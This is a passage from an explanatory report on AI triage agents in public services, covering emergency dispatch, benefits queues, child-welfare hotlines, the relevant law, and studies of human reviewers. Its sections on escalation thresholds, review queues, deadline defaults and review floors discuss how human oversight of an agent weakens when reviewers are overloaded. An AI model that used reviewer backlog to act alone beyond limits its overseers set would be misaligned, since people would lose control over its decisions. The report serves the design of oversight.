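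Recording the waits would be a smaller step, and it would help whether or not the AI stays. Some other US cities with nurse lines already track nurse-ordered ambulances and set time standards for them. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants Seattle to track them too. AMR would have to agree, because the new five-year contract it signed in 2025 keeps the exemption.

### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

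New Orleans lets AI do more in a much smaller set of cases. When two cars collide on a busy road, dozens of drivers may call 911, and a person with another emergency has to wait behind them. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes how the city's 911 agency uses a tool from Carbyne to screen such calls. The tool can answer only if all the call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported. If the caller is reporting the same crash, the tool gives information or updates. Otherwise it routes the call to a person. The agency has used the tool for about two years and says callers can reach a person when they need to.

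The New Orleans arrangement looks safer than Seattle's, even though its software may handle a call without human approval and Seattle has a person approve each diversion. The two conditions in New Orleans are facts that a computer can check, so they hold even when the model is overconfident. If the software wrongly treats a call as a duplicate, dispatchers already know about a crash nearby, and a crew that goes there may find what the caller was trying to report. The caller's alternative is also worse than in Seattle, since no call-taker is free.

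The tool can still make a mistake that nobody notices. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 13 hectares, which could include hundreds of homes in a dense district. One commenter on the news asked what would happen to a caller who has to be discreet and pretends to order a pizza, as victims of domestic violence sometimes do. If such a caller lived beside a crash, the tool would have to recognise that the call was about something else. Once the rush is over, the agency could limit this risk by having a person call back everyone the tool has dealt with. A published count of wrongly screened calls would show whether these callbacks are necessary.

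### Two kinds of benefits queue

In emergency dispatch and on the hotline, a case near the top of the queue usually gets help. In a benefits office, it may get help or be treated with suspicion, which changes what the agent should do when it is unsure.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of the country's benefits, has used AI to scan claimants' letters so that staff can read those from vulnerable people first. Other tools rank claims by the chance of error or fraud, and officials investigate the highest-ranked ones. The table shows the effect of the same two ranking errors in each queue.

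| Error | Letters from vulnerable people | Fraud investigations |
|---|---|---|
| A case that belongs 60th goes 5th | The claimant gets an early call they didn't need, and someone else waits | An honest claimant faces an investigation |
| A case that belongs 5th goes 60th | A person in danger waits | A wrong payment continues |

A provisional upgrade is a good response when the agent is unsure about a case in the letters queue, where a mistake would probably just waste a phone call. In the fraud queue, an upgrade would put people under investigation because the agent didn't understand their circumstances. This would most affect claimants whose situations are unfamiliar to the agent, such as those with an unusual family or an income from several small jobs. The cautious choice in the fraud queue is to keep the existing order and go on paying while a person looks at the file.

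The Dutch childcare-benefit affair is the best-known example of the harm a fraud queue can do. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that officials were not told why a score was high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Thousands of parents had to repay large sums, often the full benefit for a year or more because of a small paperwork mistake, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

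The model was only one cause. Officials and courts applied the repayment rules with extreme strictness, and the tax administration pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. A perfectly calibrated model would not have prevented that. The affair shows how much the harm from a ranking error depends on the steps that follow it. If officials had kept paying during their checks and asked only for the amount overpaid, most families wrongly ranked near the top would have faced some intrusive questions rather than possible ruin.

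Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications and flagged doubtful ones for a caseworker to examine more closely. The city left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a 2023 pilot with real applicants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project, which it could do because it had tested the model on live cases before relying on it, and because a closer look from a caseworker was a fairly mild consequence for the people in the pilot.

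An agent can also speed up a benefits queue by approving claims that clearly meet the rules and leaving every other claim to staff, so it never refuses a claim because it is unsure. But if it approves claims wrongly and the office later demands the money back, many claimants will already have spent it on rent. An office that lets an agent approve claims should decide in advance who bears the loss when the agent is wrong.

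Unlike the subject of a hotline report, a refused claimant knows about the decision and can appeal, so the office learns of some mistakes. The right to appeal doesn't help a claimant whom the agent has wrongly ranked 60th, because that person gets no letter about the ranking and has nothing to appeal.

### What the law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as well as systems that classify emergency calls, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. The Act's list does not name child-welfare hotlines, though some might count as an essential public service. A system that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. A tool that scores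 families from their records almost certainly does profile them.

Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them enough support. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except for certain biometric identifications, which two people must confirm. An agent could therefore upgrade reports by itself under the Act if trained staff could see what it was doing and reverse it. Letting it close reports that nobody then checks would be much harder to defend.

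Seattle's system would count as high-risk in the EU. Dispatchers' freedom to ignore a prompt would meet part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But the Act also requires the organisation to monitor the system's performance and to tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. Seattle did not tell callers about its system for more than two years.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, with more time for some systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An operator should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system.

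Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, though national law can make exceptions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. So the rule may still apply to a benefits office even if an official signs whatever the agent proposes.

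The United States has no general equivalent. For federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as a person's access to government services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for it, including testing before use, continued monitoring, trained operators, suitable human oversight and a way for people to seek human review or appeal. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver. A tool that only orders a queue may still determine the outcome for someone if a low rank delays their claim until it is too late to prevent an eviction. But an agency could argue that the memorandum doesn't cover such a tool, because the later decision rests on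 the file and not on the rank.

The memorandum doesn't bind cities, counties or states, which run most of the services that use triage agents, including Seattle's dispatch centre and Allegheny County's hotline. Some programmes have their own rules. States administer food assistance, but federal regulations generally reserve its eligibility interviews and decisions for public employees. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, officials have had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments.

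Nearly all these duties concern whether a person could have overruled the system's decision or can review it afterward. They require much less follow-up on what happened to the cases that left the queue. An operator could have a trained person approve every diversion, as Seattle does, and still never learn which diversions were wrong.

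## Escalating when reviewers are scarce

Every escalated case joins a second queue to wait for a reviewer. The threshold 1 − r/w is correct only if every review adds the same burden, but when several cases are already waiting, each new one also delays the cases behind it. An agent that escalates too freely can leave its most doubtful cases unread for hours.

### The review queue

Suppose the hotline has one reviewer, who clears 10 cases an hour on average. If the agent escalates λ cases an hour and the reviewer can clear μ, the average time from escalation to answer is

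time = 1/(μ − λ) hours

| Escalations per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |

Going from 8 to 9.5 escalations an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the time it takes to get an answer. A reviewer who is idle for ten minutes at noon can't use those minutes in the rush at three o'clock, and a nearly full schedule leaves little room to catch up. At 10 escalations an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit.

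The formula assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate and that one reviewer reads them in order without a break. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. The results are long-run averages, which a queue that starts empty each morning may not reach within one shift.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review starts:

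wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). Setting v to 1 and adding the six-minute review gives the times in the table. If every review took six minutes, v would be 0, and at 9 escalations an hour an answer would take 33 minutes instead of an hour. On a real hotline v could well be above 1, because some reviews are a quick confirmation and others need several phone calls. Reports that arrive in bursts, for example at the end of the school day, also lengthen the wait.

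Reviewers answer escalations much sooner, on average, when they share a queue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, gives the formula for several reviewers. With two reviewers and 18 escalations an hour, the average time to an answer is 32 minutes if they share one queue and an hour if each has a separate queue receiving 9 an hour. Sharing works only if either reviewer can read any case.

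### Why a fixed threshold fails in a busy hour

One more escalation adds much more total waiting than the escalated case's own wait. The average number of cases in the review queue is λ/(μ − λ), and its derivative with respect to λ is μ/(μ − λ)², which is the number of hours of waiting that each additional escalation adds across all cases. Suppose the operator counts an hour's wait for one case as a loss of 0.1 reviews, and a wrong downgrade is still as bad as losing 50 reviews.

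| Escalations per hour | Waiting added by one more escalation | Full cost of a review | Threshold for a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 hours | 1.25 reviews | 97.5% |
| 9 | 10 hours | 2 reviews | 96% |
| 9.5 | 40 hours | 5 reviews | 90% |

With no queue, the threshold would be 98%. An agent that is 92% sure a report can wait should therefore escalate it in a quiet hour but downgrade it without review in a very busy one. A lower threshold also reduces the number of escalations, which shortens the queue, so the operator has to work out the threshold and the queue length together.

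Online platforms nevertheless typically use fixed thresholds to choose which posts a person should review, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). The paper also points out that the delay in getting an answer depends on the system's earlier escalations.

An agent can also respond to the current backlog instead of an hourly average. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that the best policy escalates a case when the expected loss from acting alone is at least the price of a review plus the future delay that one more case would cause. As the backlog grows, the agent should keep more of the cases it is confident about. An agent that becomes less reliable should escalate more only if the added risk of errors outweighs the added crowding. It may not, because an unreliable agent will have many more cases to escalate in the hours ahead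 and may need to save some of the reviewers' time for them.

### Simulated backlogs and tired reviewers

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a paper from October 2026, the agent has to learn its threshold while the queue is running. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the agent either accepts each answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right but take time. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the agent uses the share that agree as its confidence. At first it doesn't know how accurate each level of confidence is, and it learns this only after the experts answer the questions it escalates.

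The researchers tested this with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions and a simulated queue. They measured avoidable cost, meaning the cost beyond that of the best policy for an agent that knew the accuracies from the start. In a test on the medical questions, the experts completed one review every five steps on average. Methods that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time, and their avoidable cost was more than 200 times that of the best method that took the queue into account. The difference disappeared when the experts answered immediately. The factor of 200 is so large partly because the best method came very close to the ideal, but the evidence that taking the queue into account helps is convincing.

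Adjusting for the backlog doesn't make up for unreliable confidence estimates. On the medical questions, the larger Qwen model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agreed. A method that adjusted for the backlog but treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method on those questions.

Reviewers adjust to a backlog too, whatever the agent does. Bartolucci and Vivo (May 2026) model a team that chooses which of an AI system's drafts to check. Missed errors can come back as extra work. Reviewers check a draft only if its risk of error is high enough to justify delaying everything else. In one example, risky drafts became more common, which lengthened the queue, and the minimum risk at which reviewers would check a draft rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong would then go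 unchecked, even though such drafts had become more common.

Returning errors can also make cases wait longer, even when AI reduces the average staff time per case. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a case takes an average of an hour of staff time by hand and 51 minutes with AI, but a few AI cases take very long because an error comes back. If a case arrives every two hours on average, the average wait before staff start on it is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Waits are shorter with AI only when the team is already busy more than about three-quarters of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo derive these results from assumptions, without workplace data, so the results show how the effect arises but not how large it would be on a hotline.

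Neither of these models accounts for reviewers becoming less accurate as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, published in April. Their simulated reviewer improves over the first few cases, then becomes less accurate with each further case, and the agent learns to take into account how many cases the reviewer has seen. They tested the method on four image collections, including colon tissue slides, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Averaged over all levels of coverage, accuracy was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On one collection, the gain was 5.0 points when the reviewer tired quickly and 0.8 when the reviewer hardly tired.

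The reviewers were simulated, every case was equally tiring, and nobody recovered during a session, so a short break would have had no effect. One test used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which real radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues found that their method still did best with this pattern.

For the hotline, though, fatigue of this size hardly changes which cases the agent should escalate. If the share of urgent reports the reviewer misses rises from 22% to 34%, the threshold for a downgrade falls only from 97.4% to 97.0%, ignoring the queue and any downgrades the reviewer wrongly refuses. The change is small because even a tired reviewer catches most urgent reports. Fatigue is therefore a better reason to give reviewers breaks and shorter shifts than to let the agent decide more cases itself.

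### Letting a stronger model read first

A cascade can shorten the review queue without lowering the standard an agent must meet to act alone. A cheap model decides the clear cases, a stronger and more expensive model rereads the doubtful ones, and people review those still in doubt. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a cascade from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, another with 8 billion, and a human expert, whose answers they assumed to be correct. On general and medical questions, the cascade was usually more accurate than a single model, and it cost less.

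The saving depends on how well the first model's confidence predicts its errors. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one small model escalated 30% of its decisions to a larger one. Together they were right 94.2% of the time, the same as the larger model alone, at 37% of the cost. In a different test, another small model escalated 56% of its decisions, and the pair cost 8% more than the larger model alone and was no more accurate.

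A study of legal cases from August 2026 shows how much work can remain for people. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system had to predict from the facts whether the court found a violation, or else leave the case to a lawyer. With an accuracy target of 95%, these were the results before and after tuning:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
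|---|---|---|
| Cases decided without a person | 29% | 14% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Errors that went to a person instead | 72.1% | 96.3% |
| Share of all cases decided wrongly without a person | 3.8% | 0.5% |

At the tuned rate, the hotline's agent would decide 14 reports a day and make a mistake about every second day. The reviewer would need 8.6 hours to read the other 86 reports. The accuracy limit was also unreliable for the rarer outcome, "no violation", where the error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of random splits of the data. A hotline would have the same problem with whichever outcome is rare.

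Saka recommends a cascade to reduce this load but didn't test one. The results in the table come from a simple word-count model, which would be the first stage. It is doubtful that a language model could settle many of the remaining 86%. In a separate comparison on 200 of the cases, which paired cases with a violation against cases without one, GPT-5.5 gave the higher probability to the case with a violation in 85.1% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for the word-count model. That difference is too small to show which model is better.

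A stronger second model can still help by settling only a few cases. If the agent escalates 9.5 cases an hour and the second model settles 1.5 of them, the average time to get a person's answer falls from two hours to 30 minutes. Unfamiliar cases should still go straight to a person, because the second model may be unfamiliar with them too.

### Where an escalated case should wait

A case waiting for a reviewer also needs a place in the main queue. The agent can put it where it most likely belongs, put it in the most urgent place it could plausibly belong, or move it up the longer it waits.

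Suppose the agent escalates a report at 9 a.m. The report has a 20% chance of being urgent, and it most likely belongs 45th in the ranking but could belong as high as 12th. An investigator leaves every six minutes from 9:06, taking the top report, and the 20th and last leaves at 11:00. If the escalated report is given a visit, the report that loses its visit has a 10% chance of being urgent. The agent escalates λ = 9 cases an hour, reviewers can answer μ = 10 an hour, and the chance that a case is still unanswered after t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t) = e^(−t).

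| Where the report waits | What happens if nobody has read it | Chance of this | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely place, 45th | It gets no visit today | 13.5% | 2.2 reviews |
| Worst plausible place, 12th | An investigator leaves for it at 10:12 | 30% | 2.2 reviews |
| Rises from 45th to 20th by 11:00 | An investigator leaves for it at 11:00 | 13.5% | 1.5 reviews |

If nobody visits the unread report, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 reviews. Visiting it before anyone has read it displaces another report, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. If a reviewer answers in time and is right, the report takes a visit only when it is urgent, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Raising the report's place in the ranking over time works best because the reviewer gets the full two hours and the report isn't dropped if no answer comes.

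The result depends on which report loses its visit. If that report had a 30% chance of being urgent, an unread visit would lose 15 reviews, and leaving the doubtful report where it was would be better. A report should therefore rise only past others that are less likely to be urgent, and the limit of three visits a day for doubtful reports should still apply. Emergency dispatch has no time for a gradual rise, so a doubtful call that could be life-threatening should start at the priority it would get if the worst plausible case were true.

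The daily limit matters even when an agent is cautious for good reasons. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that triages readings from patients monitored at home. It rated 105 of 467 readings as more urgent than most of the clinicians did, and 38 as less urgent. This caution was often defensible. Two doctors reviewed the 17 readings the agent had placed at least two levels higher. One thought two were truly over-triaged, and the other thought only one was.

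### When nobody answers by the deadline

*SARC* requires every escalation to have a time limit, based on how long the action can still be undone. If no one answers in time, the system treats the action as refused. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager to answer before it is refused.

Refusing is the safe choice if the agent wants to close a case, but not if it wants to upgrade one, since an urgent case would then stay low in the queue. A triage service needs a separate default for each action:

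| The agent proposes to | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Close or divert a case | The case stays in the main queue |
| Downgrade a case | The case keeps its place |
| Upgrade a case | The case moves up provisionally, within the daily limit |
| Start a fraud investigation | No investigation starts, and payments continue |

The hotline should alert a second person before the deadline, for example at 10:30 for a decision due at 11:00. A case that passes its deadline should stay in the review queue, and the hotline should record that nobody read it. Otherwise someone could later mistake the default for a reviewer's decision.

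Default actions are meant for exceptional cases. According to *SARC*, escalation is too slow to count as oversight if the average wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. The operator must then add reviewers, change what the agent escalates or forbid the action.

### Whether understaffing should set the safety level

The danger of lowering the threshold when reviewers are busy is that an agency could cut its reviewers, leaving the agent to decide more cases alone, and the result would still be optimal under the formula. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* reports a simulation, with invented accuracies, in which the experts slowed from one review per step to one every five steps. The share of questions with a correct final answer fell from 99.4% to 77.1%. The average queue stayed below one case throughout, so a manager who watched only the queue would have missed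 the drop in accuracy.

One response is to set a floor, a set of cases that a person must always review however long the queue is. Wang and Rachev show that any limit on the risk the agent may take alone implies a minimum workload for people. If the reviewers can't handle that workload, no policy can both stay within the limit and stop the queue from growing forever. Suppose the hotline's floor comes to 60 reviews a day and its reviewer has time for 50. The agent may not decide the other 10 alone, so they wait under the deadline rules, and the hotline reports the daily shortfall to whoever sets its budget. The agent can still adjust its threshold for the busy hour, but only for cases outside the floor. If the agent becomes less reliable, the floor has to rise, even though this will often happen when the reviewers are already overloaded.

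*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends a maximum load per reviewer. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A hotline can't slow the arrival of reports, but it could pause work that doesn't affect today's visits, such as reviewing whether a report belongs 50th or 60th. Diverting more cases would also relieve the reviewers, but it would hide mistakes.

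The floor doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agency short of money can set a low floor and truthfully report no shortfall. So someone other than the person who pays the reviewers should set it. But keeping the threshold fixed doesn't protect the public from understaffing either. If the agent escalates 10.5 cases an hour to a reviewer who can clear 10, the backlog grows by about four cases in every eight-hour shift, and some will be urgent reports that nobody has read.

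## What to tell the reviewer, and whether review corrects the ranking

The hotline's reviewer clears about 10 escalated reports an hour, or one every six minutes. If the agent passes on a report without explaining its doubt, the reviewer will spend much of that time working out what to check. A good hand-over note prevents this, but it helps only if reviewers use it and make better decisions than the agent would have made alone. The evidence on both points is mixed.

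### The hand-over note

A useful statement of doubt gives the range of ranks the case could have, the reason for the doubt, the missing fact, and what would change the ranking. The range shows whether the reviewer's decision could affect a visit today. Naming the missing fact shows the reviewer what to look for, and knowing what would change the ranking helps them decide when to stop looking.

Suppose a school nurse reports that a six-year-old boy has a burn on his forearm, which he says came from an iron. The family moved from another state in June, and the county's database shows no earlier reports about them. The agent puts the report 24th and escalates it. This is a poor note:

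> Report 61. Urgency score 0.63. Confidence: low. This case may require further attention. Please use your professional judgment.

The reviewer learns from this only that the agent is unsure. This is a better note:

> Report 61, about a burn on a six-year-old boy, could belong anywhere from 9th to 38th. The ranking is in doubt because the database shows no earlier reports, but the family lived in another state until June, and the agent doesn't know whether that state has reports about them. An earlier report of an injury would move the case to about 10th, and a doctor's opinion that the burn was an accident would move it to about 35th. A decision is needed by 11 a.m., and if nobody answers, the report gets a provisional visit. The agent's best guess is 24th, with no visit today.

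The reviewer can now resolve the question with one or two phone calls. The note also shows the input behind the ranking, so a reviewer who knows the family can immediately see if "no earlier reports" is wrong.

To tell the reviewer what would change the ranking, the agent should rank the report again with different values for the missing fact. Asking a language model to explain its ranking is less reliable, because it can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result.

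### How caseworkers read a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams discussed 207 reports and decided which to investigate. Randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. They were supposed to form a view before looking at the score, then take it into account.

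The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores "useless". Nobody questioned scores that matched the team's view, but the caseworkers usually explained away those that didn't, often by pointing out that the tool relied on the family's history and didn't use information from the current report. That was true, and sometimes it was a good reason to disagree.

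Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching, and in the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who already had an open case on the child. Across all decisions, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and whether the team chose to investigate.

The study covers one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It is still good evidence of how people talk about scores, because the teams had to make decisions on real reports.

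Ignoring a middling score can be sensible, since it gives little reason to change a yes-or-no decision, but this scale made a low risk look middling. One team found a score of 8 uninformative because it seemed to match their own uncertainty, yet children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen also displayed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, observed the same habit in another Colorado county, where a score of 15 looked close to the top of the scale but meant a 14% chance of removal, compared with 48% for a score of 20.

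The two studies suggest that people will use the most prominent figure and ignore the one that explains it, so a hotline should display one figure that relates directly to the decision, such as the range of places a case might hold in the ranking, shown next to the cutoff at 20th. Neither study compared numbers with words, so we can't tell from them which is better. If the agent uses words such as "likely", each should stand for a fixed range of probabilities, since one reviewer may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

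### Whether to show the agent's guess

The agent's best guess may be useful even when it is uncertain. But a reviewer who sees it before assessing the case may accept it without checking, a mistake researchers call automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool that is usually right.

Teams in the two Colorado counties saw the score at different points. In Douglas County they saw it after forming a view, and it almost never changed their decision. In Grimon and Mills's county they saw it after hearing the report but before discussing it, and children there did better when the score was available. This is weak evidence for showing the score early, because the counties also differed in other ways and the two studies measured different things. In a 2022 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had given mixed results on whether asking people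 for a decision before showing them a recommendation helps.

On the hotline, a reasonable compromise is to hide the last line of the note until the reviewer has recorded a first view. This takes a few seconds and lets the operator count how often the agent's guess changes a decision and how often the change is an improvement. The range still reveals part of the guess, since most people would assume that a report between 9th and 38th belongs near the middle of that range. An emergency dispatcher has no time for two steps and should see everything at once.

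### Whether to state doubt every time

The main reason to state doubt on every case is that people take silence for certainty. Doubtful cases may also be the ones where reviewers most need help. In Grimon and Mills's trial, almost all the benefit of the score came from reports where the team's own notes showed uncertainty, such as the word "unclear" or a question mark. But the tool did not display any doubt about its scores, so the result only indirectly supports stating the agent's doubt.

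A warning that appears on all 100 reports doesn't help reviewers choose among them, and they will soon stop reading it. It can also shift blame to the reviewer. If every note includes a reminder to use professional judgment and a child then comes to harm, the record will show that the system gave a warning, even if the reviewer had no time to act on it. Caseworkers already worry about how a score will look afterwards. One team in Douglas County feared that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score".

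The operator can avoid most of this by recording a range for every report but displaying the range only when it crosses the cutoff. When the agent states a doubt, it should name something the reviewer can check. The hotline should also record whether the reviewer had time to check it.

### How well people screen alone

Reviewers also make mistakes without an agent, so it is unfair to judge a combined system against perfect screening. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted on 8 October 2026, describes ordinary screening. Kentucky's staff already use a structured form that produces an automated recommendation, and the process includes consultation before the final decision.

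The review covers three common criticisms: the screening criteria are narrower than the law, repeated reports are not linked, and neglect screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty. Lawmakers had asked for an outline of the process and statistics on the number and outcomes of reports, not a test of how often screeners are right. The review is therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes people make than to how often they make them.

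Using records of California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculated that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of the decisions not to investigate were probably right, because the maltreatment may have started later or the earlier report may have described something minor. But this rough figure suggests that human screening misses many children, and that an agent could help without being very accurate.

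The criticism about unlinked reports also applies to human review. If an agent's database wrongly returns zero related reports, a reviewer who reads each report separately will miss the connection too and will not correct the agent's mistake.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

The most direct evidence on whether reviewers catch a tool's errors comes from the fault in Allegheny County's scoring tool. For each report, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score the call worker saw with the score the tool would have shown with the right inputs. They could then see whether workers followed the faulty score or acted as if they had seen the correct one.

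The data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, and the county began using the tool in August 2016. The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports without a score and reports tied to open investigations, which left 11,802.

They first checked that workers used the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score made investigation the default, the county investigated 58% before the tool and 71% afterwards.

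The workers didn't follow the faulty scores blindly, though. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of those whose score was correct or too high. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been about the same. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

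Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports for which the screen showed investigation as the default, and 57% of those where that default was a mistake. The difference is in the right direction, but the 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues had only 41 reports with a mistaken default, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias, since workers investigated these reports more often than similar ones without the default, even though the families were less likely to need services.

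The main limit on all these results is that the fault did not affect reports at random. In the reanalysis, reports with scores that were too low were riskier than other reports with the same correct score. Workers may have investigated them because the calls sounded alarming, without suspecting that the scores were wrong. The study therefore shows that workers used other information, but not that they detected the fault. Most of the errors were also small. In the reanalysis, only 10% of the reports whose correct score called for the default were off by more than five points.

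The correct score was also an imperfect standard, so a worker who disagreed with it may sometimes have been right. At the time, the score was the higher of two predictions, one for removal from home and one for another report to the hotline. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

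De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the county's records, which showed the family's real history even when the tool had received zeros, and that many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The second advantage may fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child-abuse hotline followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without it.

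The tool displayed a score without its inputs. If it had shown "earlier reports: 0", workers might have noticed the fault. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might also have trusted this summary and stopped opening the records. A hand-over note has the same risk, so it should link each fact it relies on to the original record.

### Trials of risk scores in child welfare

The Allegheny study compares decisions with scores, while Grimon and Mills's randomised trial measured what happened to the children. From November 2020 to March 2022, a large Colorado county randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to two groups. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for children in one group but not the other. The researchers then compared the two groups' hospital records.

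Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the other group. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this result alone is not conclusive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference that would arise by chance 4.6% of the time under the same assumption. The county investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, so the improvement didn't come from more investigations.

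The teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores, rather than simply investigating those with the highest scores. The investigation rate barely changed with the score, with or without the tool. With the tool, children they decided not to investigate had less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for the current report. The discussion notes mention siblings, custody and recent changes slightly more often with the tool, which fits this explanation but can't prove it.

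The trial shows that the score improved people's decisions. It is harder to tell whether people made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of children. Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done by assuming that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. For children whom only the teams had investigated, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of benefits from a visit.

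Even with this generous assumption, people who had the score did at least as well as the algorithm alone unless a visit had an implausibly large benefit. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence on fairness is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions. The algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families for investigation than the teams did.

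Other studies give mixed results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score, decisions moved towards it, unlike in the Colorado trial. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more of them entered foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall could reflect the move to foster care, but the result supports using a score to direct attention.

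*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a large county in the western US. Because of a technical limit, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones, and had less effect over time. An operator should not assume that a benefit measured in the first few months will last.

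### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

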